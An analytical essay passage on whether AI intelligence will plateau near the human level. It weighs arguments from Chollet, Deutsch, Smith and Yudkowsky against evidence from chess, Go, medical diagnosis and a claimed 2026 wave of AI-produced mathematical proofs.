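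The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 per cent when the test came out in March 2026 and 7.78 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 per cent under the standard setup, which lets the model carry forward notes to itself. With an adapter for its provider's own software, the same model scored 99.9 per cent, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with an adapter.

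So people no longer have a clear lead on the test that best matched Chollet's idea of intelligence. This doesn't refute him, because a machine that catches up with people may simply have reached the same bound. The score can't settle it, since 100 per cent covers everything at or above the human baseline. The test also counts actions within the game and ignores the enormous amount of text that the model learned from beforehand. (The human players had a lifetime of experience behind them too, though far less text.)

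A result from July is harder to reconcile with Chollet's idea that intelligence is a conversion ratio separate from memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when engineers let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as the game went on. The model itself did not change, but better memory made the system a more efficient learner.

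### Judgment from sparse data

Smith had raised a similar possibility about a year before Chollet's posts. He suggested that people specialise in extracting patterns from sparse data, turning those patterns into intuition and judgment, and putting them into words, and that they may have "basically approached the theoretical maximum" in these areas. His example was the mathematician Terence Tao, who seems superhuman when discussing mathematics but, Smith thought, would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to get lunch. Smith predicted that AI would surpass Tao at mathematics but might never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.

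His reason is that data contain a limited amount of information, and no amount of intelligence can extract more. That is true, and it guarantees a bound for any fixed set of data, but it doesn't show that people are near the bound. The lunch example is weak evidence that they are. Tao has spent decades on mathematics and presumably much less time on restaurants. Choosing lunch also leaves little room for improvement, because most of the options are fine. And a friend recommending a restaurant may lack information about the other person's tastes, rather than skill at using it. A system with a record of every meal that person had enjoyed might do better without being a more efficient learner.

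Smith himself doesn't put much weight on the claim. He writes that nobody knows yet whether people had already reached diminishing returns, and he spends most of the article on why machines might transform the economy even if people had.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found quantum computing, argues for a different kind of bound. He thinks people are universal explainers, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, a machine could think faster and remember more than people, but it couldn't understand anything that people could never understand.

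Deutsch explained the reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the episode *David Deutsch*, starting with hardware. A brain can run any program that a computer can, until it runs out of time or memory, and people can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The remaining question is whether some ideas would stay out of reach however much hardware people added. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that such ideas exist, and that people might be as unable to understand them as chimpanzees are to understand quantum theory.

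Deutsch answers Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity*, and *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces the main passages. He argues that if human minds fall short in speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they fall short in any other way, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than believing in the supernatural. This last step is the weak one, because something can have an explanation that a particular kind of mind cannot grasp. Assuming that people can grasp every explanation amounts to assuming that they are universal. One commenter adds that if there were a thought no human could think, no human could point to it as a counterexample.

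Patel objected that people differ widely in ability. In one survey, more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, at which people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that too many people are affected for the cause to be defective hardware, so it must be software, by which he means what people have learned, what they want and the culture they grew up in. He gave the example of some of his relatives, who had to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel then brought up identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, and Deutsch said the studies may have failed to control for something in how families treat such children.

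Whoever is right about the twins, Deutsch's reply makes it harder to use his argument to predict a plateau. He holds that one person can devise a new branch of physics while another with an equally good brain can't read a licence, because their brains run different software. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody could rewire it precisely enough. On this account, software makes an immense practical difference between minds that are all universal in principle, and nothing in the argument implies that the best human software is the best possible.

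Universality limits what a mind can eventually understand, but not how quickly it can do so. A universal explainer that ran 10,000 times faster than a person would do about five years of full-time work in an hour. People could keep up only by speeding up their own brains to match, which a faster computer doesn't do. Another commenter says that as a small child he could have learned every symbol manipulation in Boolean logic, but would have had no idea what any of it was for.

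In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general and want AI developers to aim for specialised systems. If humans are specialists, the most room to improve on their performance is probably in tasks they are not specialised for.

### Why people are not smarter already

Many who think intelligence can go far beyond the human level start from how the human brain evolved. MIRI points out that humans are a young species, so natural selection has had little time to explore designs for general intelligence. Anatomy also limited how large a baby's head could grow, because a wider birth canal would make walking harder. And selection works by small changes, each of which has to be useful or at least harmless at the time. Yudkowsky notes in his reply to Chollet that no animal ever evolved steel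 bones or wheels, although engineers find both quite practical.

In *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session, Bostrom called humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and said that they fill this niche because they got there first. The idea is that if intelligence rises gradually over evolutionary time, the first species able to develop technology will be only just intelligent enough to do so. Civilisation then develops far too quickly for evolution to add much more intelligence. The intelligence needed to start smelting metal has no obvious connection to the most that any mind could have, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close.

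This is a good reason to doubt that people are at the top of the range, but the timing doesn't fit as neatly as Bostrom's remark suggests. Farming began only about 12,000 years ago, in the last twentieth of the history of *Homo sapiens*, yet the earliest skulls of the species already fall within the present range of brain sizes. People seem to have had most of the necessary intelligence long before then, and perhaps lacked a stable climate, denser populations or a large enough stock of know-how passed down from earlier generations. If so, humans may be some way above the minimum needed for civilization.

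The long stretch without clear growth in brain size also supports an argument on the other side. If more intelligence were so useful, we would expect selection to have produced it. Geneticists have improved the memory of mice by increasing one type of receptor in the brain, but such easy improvements don't seem to have spread in the wild. A plausible explanation is that selection raised intelligence until the disadvantages of a further increase outweighed the benefits.

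*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* lists several of these costs: larger brains need more calories, are harder to give birth to, take longer to develop and are harder to organise. Energy may be the most important. An animal can't cut its brain's energy use during a famine, so the energy it can sustain through lean periods limits its brain size, according to *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*. In breeding experiments, male guppies from lines bred for larger brains learned a spatial task better (*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*), but large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks (*The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*). Cognitive ability can also improve without a larger brain. *Brain size, gut size and cognitive abilities* (Goncerzewicz, Górkiewicz and colleagues, 2022)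 found that mice bred for a high metabolic rate did better on cognitive tasks than other mice, and had bigger guts but no bigger brains.

Let $x$ be an animal's intelligence, $B(x)$ the amount that intelligence adds to its reproduction, and $C(x)$ the amount it takes away. Selection settles where one more unit of intelligence would add as much as it takes away, $B'(x) = C'(x)$. The benefit $B(x)$ is still rising at that point. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $B(x) = 12\sqrt{x}$ and each unit of intelligence takes away 2. Selection then stops at $x = 9$. If each unit takes away 1 instead, selection continues to $x = 36$. So even if human intelligence is exactly where the benefits and drawbacks balanced for a hunter-gatherer, that level depends on the drawbacks as well as the benefits. It would be evidence of an upper bound only if the benefit itself had levelled off.

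Natural selection favours intelligence to the extent that it leads to more surviving descendants, not more inventions or proofs. When someone thinks of a better fish trap, the neighbours benefit by copying it, but only the inventor has to feed the larger brain. Selection would therefore tend to stop short of the level of intelligence that would be best for the group.

AI developers face different constraints from those on the evolution of the brain. The size of their hardware isn't limited by the birth canal or by the need to survive food shortages. Energy still costs money, and MIRI concedes that today's transistors are far less energy-efficient than neurons. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, and a developer with a reason to use 20 megawatts can buy them. Organisation constrains both brains and AI, because the parts of a larger system have to exchange more information, which takes time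 and wiring whatever the parts are made of.

Some tradeoffs would apply to any mind. Drugs that sharpen attention, such as modafinil, tend to help people who score poorly without them and do little for people who score well, or even lower their scores. Too much focus keeps a person working on an approach that has failed, and too little makes them abandon one that would have worked. An AI also has to decide when to give up. The best amount of persistence depends on the task, though, and a system that judged it more accurately would be more intelligent.

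The evolutionary evidence suggests that intelligence can exceed the human level, though less strongly than Bostrom's phrase implies. It shows that human intelligence reflects constraints that mostly don't apply to machines, but not how much more ability is possible without them.

### Neurons and transistors

Comparing hardware gives at least one number. In If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could think at least 10,000 times faster than people. They take a transistor to switch a billion times a second and a fast neuron to fire a hundred times a second, which is a ratio of ten million. They then allow for a neuron's firing being more complicated than a transistor's switching, by supposing that it takes a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of a single firing:

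$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{switches per second}}{10^{3}\ \text{switches per firing}\times 10^{2}\ \text{firings per second}} = 10^{4}$$

Yudkowsky and Soares intend this as an indication of what physics allows, not as an estimate of what a faithful simulation of a neuron would take. It still rests on several assumptions. The thousand switches cover only the signal that a neuron sends. Working out whether the neuron should fire is a separate calculation, and they say there is no consensus on how many transistors it needs. They would be surprised if the shortest chain of steps were much longer than a thousand. The advantage is inversely proportional to the guessed number of switches, so if each firing took 100,000 switches, the advantage would be a hundredfold.

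The calculation also assumes that every neuron has its own circuitry and that all the circuits work at once, as neurons do. Current computers share their circuits between many operations and spend much of their time moving data in and out of memory. The calculation further assumes that the machine's software already does what a brain does, and researchers can't use the calculation to find out what that software would have to do.

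These points don't make 10,000 a bad guess at the possible speedup. Current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than people, as MIRI notes, on hardware that nobody designed to imitate a brain. But the figure is for speed alone, and Chollet and Deutsch both accept that machines will be faster. It is evidence against a bound on how much a mind can get done in a week, but is irrelevant to whether there is a bound on what a mind can learn from a given set of facts.

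### The 2017 exchange

Chollet had made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, where he argued that general intelligence does not exist. He relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concluded that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by the essay and called this use of the theorem an unpromising sign.

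Yudkowsky's reply explains what is wrong with it. Almost all of the possible problems that the theorem averages over have no pattern in them, like an endless run of fair coin flips. The real world is full of patterns, and in such a world some learners are more general than others. Laplace's rule handles a coin of any bias, a person can also spot alternation, and Solomonoff induction can learn anything a short program could produce. People can walk on the Moon, which no ancestor had to do, and octopuses can't. (Towell uses the same theorem against Chollet's ball, and the same answer applies. His point about working memory survives without it.)

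Chollet also argued that a brain's surroundings limit what it can do. He wrote that a clever child raised in the jungle without other people would be "but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve the great open problems at a rate that matches their IQs. In his view, most of what looks like human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. He concluded that a civilisation might build superhuman AI, but that no single mind could, and that no single AI could build its successor.

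Yudkowsky answers each of these arguments with much the same question: why doesn't it also prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees? Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, but even the smartest of them has not built a rocket. He adds that the variation among people is a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's brain, for example, was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. He also thinks human brains combine badly in groups, because speech carries so little information. As evidence, he cites the game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online.

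The chimpanzee question is a good objection to arguments that are too general, such as Chollet's point about surroundings. It is a weaker objection to a claim about a particular limit. If Chollet's later view is correct and learners approach an optimum, chimpanzees could be far from it and people close to it without contradiction. The Kasparov game is a single game in which a forum of strangers had to agree on each move, and a well-run laboratory pools its knowledge much better than that. Still, the essay's claim about individuals needed a reason to think that an AI would be limited in the ways a single person is, and Chollet gave none that applies to a system that can be copied.

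Yudkowsky also expects people to assume that anything with an upper bound is safe, a mistake he calls "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite, for example, but still far too great for a fireproof suit to protect anyone.

### From efficiency to total ability

In 2017 Chollet denied that general intelligence exists, but by 2026 he was saying that it has an optimum and that people are near it. The later claim is more careful, and it might be true for many kinds of learning. It would still not produce a plateau by itself, because what a mind can do depends on how much experience and computation it has as well as how efficiently it uses them.

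For some problems in statistics, the most efficient unbiased method is known. Suppose someone wants to measure a quantity, and each measurement has a random, bell-curve error with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ measurements gives a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and mathematicians have proved that no unbiased method does better. Efficiency is then at its limit, but more measurements still improve the answer. The typical error is $\sigma/10$ with 100 measurements and $\sigma/1000$ with a million, so a system that can handle a million gets an answer 100 times more precise than one that can handle only 100, with the same efficiency.

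More computation doesn't always help so much. If each further step of planning doubles the number of possibilities to check, a mind that runs 10,000 times faster and checks them all can look only about 13 steps further ahead in the same time. Those extra steps would be decisive in chess, but they are useless for a problem that needs little planning, such as choosing lunch.

Smith's reasons for expecting large gains are mostly of this kind. A company can run as many copies of an AI as it has computers for, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. An AI can also gather knowledge that no individual has. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump taller than a millimetre. According to Smith, nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small tricks spread across the workforce. An AI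 with cameras and sensors all over a factory could collect such tricks and test improvements to them, which would take patience and memory more than brilliance. Smith also suspects that some regularities in nature, which he calls "cloud laws", are too diffuse for a person to hold in mind or put into words, but that a machine might still learn to use them. His evidence is language, which AI systems mastered after linguists had failed for decades to reduce it to simple rules.

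Chollet would answer that people can use machines too, so memory and speed give AI no special advantage. That is partly true for now, but a notebook doesn't make a person think faster, and as machines take over more of the reasoning, the human becomes the slowest part of the system. In any case, people whose tools let them do far more than any unaided human would not be on a plateau. If intelligence is skill at finding and choosing actions, then a mind's own speed and memory are part of it, because they affect which actions it finds in time. If learning efficiency were bounded near the human level, AI would be held to that level only on tasks where more data and computation don't help.

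## What happened when machines passed the best humans

If something holds intelligence near the human level, machines' progress should slow as they approach the best people at a task, or soon after they pass them. Machines passed the best people at chess and Go some years ago, and in parts of mathematics this year, so we can check whether their progress slowed.

### Chess

The Bernstein program of 1957, the first complete chess program, was about as good as a human beginner. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was around 800. An average player has about 1500, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match is too little to show which was stronger. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902, while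 *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts it in 2005. On either date, machines took nearly half a century to go from beginner level to surpassing the best humans.

Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best humans in about 2006. The best programs gained about 43 rating points a year from 1957 to 2006, and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when the top rating was 3558. If we also split the record at 1984, when the best program was rated 1631, the gains are about 31 points a year before 1984, 58 from then until 2006, and 47 afterwards. The pre-1984 figure is rough because the 1957 rating has no good source. Progress may have slowed mildly after 2006, but it came nowhere near a plateau. The 2020 program was rated 676 points above Carlsen's best, enough to expect about 98 per cent of the points in games against him, and AI Impacts knows of no upper bound on chess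 performance.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 per cent of recent gains in chess engines' strength to computing power and the rest to better algorithms.

### Go

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than human beginners. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. Programs therefore took at least 30 years to go from beginner to champion level. That October, within five months of the match, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version would have beaten him in more than 11 per cent of games, the October version would beat him in more than half.

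MIRI describes the same history as much faster, noting that within a year Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Both accounts are right, but they start from different places. Go programs took decades to get from beginner level to the bottom of the professional range, then a year to get through it.

The October version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules of Go and was better than any human after three days of playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so its skill could not have come from imitating people. The three days cover one training run, in which the system played millions of games, but not the years DeepMind had already spent on the design.

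Machines do sometimes end up close to the best humans, when a task leaves little room for improvement. In checkers, for example, the strongest human players already lost very rarely, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Even a perfect program therefore has few chances to beat those players, and machines stopped improving at checkers because they could not play it any better.

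### How wide the human range is

Many people argue that once AI reaches the bottom of the human range of intelligence, it will reach the top almost instantly. They reason that the brains of the least and most able people are nearly identical, so the gap in their intelligence must be tiny on any scale that includes every possible mind.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, argues that a machine close to matching the least able people may still be far from matching the most able. Grace compares people to rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A rocket car that crawls because its fuel tank is broken already contains almost all the design work of a fast one, so it can be repaired in an afternoon, even though designing a fast car took two centuries. A car built from scratch that can almost crawl may need much more design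 work before it can race. Differences between people could be like those between working and broken rocket cars. If most of them come from harmful mutations, their size depends on how quickly new mutations appear and selection removes them, and would be the same however hard it was to design a better brain.

A commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better instances of a single design, and so cross the range of human ability quickly. Grace replied that with so much effort going into AI, it would be strange to have a good design and only broken examples of it. But AlphaGo Zero was almost exactly that for three days in 2017, when its design was complete and it lacked only training. Developers of language models also get large gains by giving an existing design more data and computing power. So how long a crossing takes depends on how much of the design work is done beforehand.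 It took about 49 years in chess but only three in image classification, where it was measured from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

The wider the range of human ability, the more likely progress is to stop within it if it stops for a reason unrelated to people, such as chips no longer getting cheaper. In chess, the stretch from a rating of 800 to Carlsen's 2882 is about three quarters of the distance from 800 to the best program of 2020, so a halt at a random rating along the way would probably have left machines somewhere among human players. This supports the case for a plateau, and people who think the range is narrow tend to overlook it. But a wide range gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

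### Mathematics up to September 2026

AI systems took about two years to cross the range of human ability in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, they still had trouble with high-school problems in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 they were solving problems that only top experts were expected to solve. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* places the systems of late 2025 above students and below professors. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt still put them at about the level of a contest problem. That assessment was out of date by May, when OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The news site Slashdot reported that in August the company published results on ten problems, each open for at least a decade, at a cost of about $2,000.

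On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The proof shows that it doesn't always stay smooth under a smooth outside force, because its speed can become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI, argued that the same thing can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao described their written proof as readable but incomplete.

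### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the collection in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Of all the problems, 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level.

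One of the October proofs settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a kind of puzzle. Each of many people must wear one of several colours, and each rule links two people so that one person's colour determines the other's. If all the rules can be satisfied together, a solution is easy to find by picking a colour for one person and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a puzzle where nearly all the rules can be satisfied from one where hardly any can. That means no fast method exists for telling them apart unless there are also fast methods for thousands of famous problems that experts believe have none. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that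 randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

The Unique Games result is a proof of an upper bound, which people had already reached in one case. The task is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, and an algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. So a superintelligence probably could not find a fast method with a better guarantee, although it might do better on the networks that come up in practice.

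Another of the October results was a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The spacing depends on where a formula called the zeta function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that they are all on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. This means that the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most roughly $x^{7/8}$. The full hypothesis would reduce this to roughly $x^{1/2}$. For $x = 10^{16}$, the first is $10^{14}$ and the second is $10^{8}$. The mathematician Tim Santens had thought of the result as "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*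 (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

Six weeks later Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had made the proof with Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several separate checking programs also accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof as correct based on these checks.

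Nobody yet understands why the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis works. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that much at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure the whole wave. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, when the record for one year was four. An older estimate gives a similar picture of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, so among 100 of them one would expect about 0.35 solutions in six months. The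 actual number was roughly 90 times that, although the two lists contain different problems.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This does not support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which sometimes takes only a long search.

These results are strong evidence against an upper bound near the human level in mathematics, but not yet evidence of high returns. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would be useful once people understood them.

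### Intelligence or labour

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The result could mean that each agent was brilliant, or only that OpenAI could put so many agents on one problem. The source of the main idea is also disputed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the insight and the agents mainly supplied labour. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), complained that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten it".

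The October results are harder to credit to sheer labour. OpenAI says that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues report an average of about three hours of ordinary computing per result, which rules out another swarm of 10,000. The work on the Riemann zeta function was an exception and probably took far more. They estimate that the model got through between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or pieces of words, in three hours. A person would need roughly 50 to 1,000 hours just to read that much text, but mathematicians often spend longer than that on a problem and fail to solve it.

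Knowledge matters too. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is more than most specialists ever learn. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in the Proofs and Prompts collection, found that two of the October solutions used one of his own favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and was stunned that the two problems had so little to do with each other. A system that has read nearly everything will spot such connections more easily than an equally intelligent person who hasn't. Because this discussion doesn't count knowledge as part of intelligence, some of the credit for these proofs should go to knowledge instead.

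Open problems also make machines look better than they are compared with people, because an open problem is by definition one that people have tried and failed to solve. People therefore start with a score of zero. Imagine two equally good crossword solvers who know different things. Each could fill in some clues the other left blank, and anyone who looked only at the clues the first solver left blank would think the second was better. To show that AI is better at mathematics overall, one would also want to know how often people solve problems that the AI can't.

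OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 per cent. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a more controlled test in which five AI systems worked without human help on the same 68 open problems, with $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them and the other four systems solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom had complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that outsiders don't know how much people helped. OpenAI answered the first complaint in October by disclosing how many problems it had tried, but it published its prompts for only ten of the results.

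AI systems still fail at most of the open problems they attempt. But any single mathematician would fail at nearly all of the same 4,000 problems, which range from number theory to the theory of computation, and could not attempt each one in a few hours. The Riemann case combines months of guidance from an expert, great breadth of knowledge, and far more labour than a person could supply. It shows that mathematicians had lacked more than labour, since they had worked on the problem for more than 160 years.

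One episode from the same day allows a more direct comparison. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it that day. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models. Conrad may already have noticed some of these problems, and finding an error is easier than finding a proof. But Conrad and the AI models were reading the same manuscript, so the choice of problem gave the AI no advantage.

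### Medical diagnosis

Medicine is less like a game than mathematics is, because a doctor has to decide what information to gather. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that tested this part of the job. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 per cent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 per cent, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80 and 47 per cent.

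The second pair of scores is more telling because it shows a large gap, 33 points, on typical cases, whereas generalists aren't expected to do well on the most puzzling cases a leading journal can find. But the study doesn't show that AI has passed the best humans, because it compared the AI with generalists, and the best doctors for a rare disease are the specialists who treat it. A simulated patient also answers every question from a written record, while real patients forget things, leave things out and sometimes get worse before the doctor reaches a diagnosis.

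### Fields without an answer key

In all these fields it is fairly easy to tell a right answer from a wrong one. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games because the rules of Go determine who won. Lean checks proofs, so a system can make thousands of bad attempts and keep the one that works. Even a diagnosis has a correct answer in the case notes. A system has no comparable way to check whether it has written a good peace treaty or chosen the right chief executive. Much of what people care about is similarly hard to check, so superhuman results in games and proofs can't rule out a plateau on most tasks.

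Scores can also level off while ability keeps rising. A system that gets 83 per cent on a set of diagnoses can gain only 17 more points. The supply of famous open problems is limited too, and Tao has written that AI is using up the good ones in a non-renewable way. If the pace that djbinder measured continued, the remaining 68 of his top 100 would be solved in about 13 months, and the count would then stop rising even if the systems were still improving. Chess ratings don't have this ceiling, because the opponents improve as well.

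Where there is no answer key, people usually grade the work, and their grades measure how closely it agrees with expert opinion. An AI whose judgment was better than the experts' would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. It would appear to level off near the human level even if its judgment kept improving, so a plateau in such a field would be weak evidence that AI had stopped improving.

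## Whether AI progress would stall near the human level

AI progress could stop even if far more intelligent machines are possible, because developers' methods might stop working. It would be an odd coincidence if the methods stopped working at about the human level, unless they depended on people, which they do to some extent. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, they grade much of the models' work, and until recently they did nearly all the research.

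### Learning from human work

A language model starts by learning to predict text. A perfect predictor would continue a mediocre essay with equally mediocre writing, so one might expect a model trained this way to end up about as good as the people whose text it learned from.

A model trained on human writing is not strictly limited to what the writers knew. A scientific article describes an experiment and then gives the result, so a model that could predict the result from the description would know something the authors didn't know until they ran the experiment. A model also learns from millions of people, so it can connect ideas that no single person has come across all of, as some of the October proofs did.

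Pooling many people's judgments can also remove some of their mistakes. Suppose three doctors each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two of them are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A model that learned the majority view from thousands of such answers could be right more often than any of the doctors who supplied them. It would still learn any mistake they all shared, such as one from a textbook they had all used.

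After this stage, developers usually train the model further by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts. If people grade the attempts, their ability to judge limits how far the model can improve, and their mistakes can prevent an improvement as well as hide it. But people can often recognise better work than they can produce. Many people who can't write a good joke can recognise one, so a model trained on their grades could become funnier than any of them. A model has less room to surpass its graders at writing ten-year business plans, which are nearly as hard to judge as to write.

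### Rewards that need no human judge

Developers can avoid using human data and human grades when a task can be scored automatically. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, by playing against itself. Language models are now trained in a similar way, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks each attempt, for example by running code the model wrote, and training makes successful approaches more likely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, credits this method with much of the recent progress in AI, but warns that performance may level off in fields where nothing can supply such rewards.

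Developers have tried to extend the method to ordinary office work, where it again depends on human judgment. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes an industry, now worth about $10 billion, that divides the economy into narrow specialities and hires an expert in each. For instance, an expert in buying foreign companies with borrowed money designs a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI developers buy thousands of these environments and train their models in them. AI agents increasingly speed up the design work, but the expert still sets the criteria. A model could therefore meet all of them and be no better at the job than the expert.

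Rising benchmark scores can also overstate general progress. *State of play of AI progress* points out that developers train towards the popular benchmarks instead of keeping them as unseen tests, so a model that goes from 5 to 80 per cent on one of them may have improved much less at everything else.

### "The Goodhart Singularity"

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed turns these worries into an argument about self-improving AI. He predicts that AI systems that take over AI research will not quickly become superintelligent in other fields. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that a data centre full of AI systems doing research, cut off from the world, would keep raising its benchmark scores but only seem to approach superintelligence.

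Reed's main premise is that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. Programming was an early success because the internet holds an enormous amount of actual code. For most other work, it holds only descriptions and advice. In Reed's example, a model that has read a lot of strategy advice for the card game Dominion can write persuasively about the game and still play it badly, because it learned to produce advice that looks good. He thinks the same is true of negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company, and that more efficient learning would not help much because the relevant records mostly don't exist.

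Reed also doubts that AI researchers could simulate the missing practice. They would need to know whether the simulation was accurate, and even in programming, automatic grading is unreliable. On one well-known benchmark, the people who maintain the software would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Markets are even harder to simulate, because no one knows what customers want until they choose. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, in which the plans he spends weeks making are useless within five minutes.

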